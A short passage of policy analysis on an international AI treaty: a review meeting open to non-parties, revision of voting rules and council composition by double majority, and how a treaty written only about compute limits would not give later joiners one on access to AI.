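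An AI treaty could provide for a similar meeting within two years of entry into force. It would be open to states that had not joined, and the parties could revise the voting rules and the composition of the council by a double majority instead of unanimity. The drafting states would have a reason to make concessions if they still needed more members. However, they would already have settled the treaty's subject. If they had written it only about limits on AI, later joiners could vote on how much computing power a training run may use, but those votes would not give them a treaty on access to AI.
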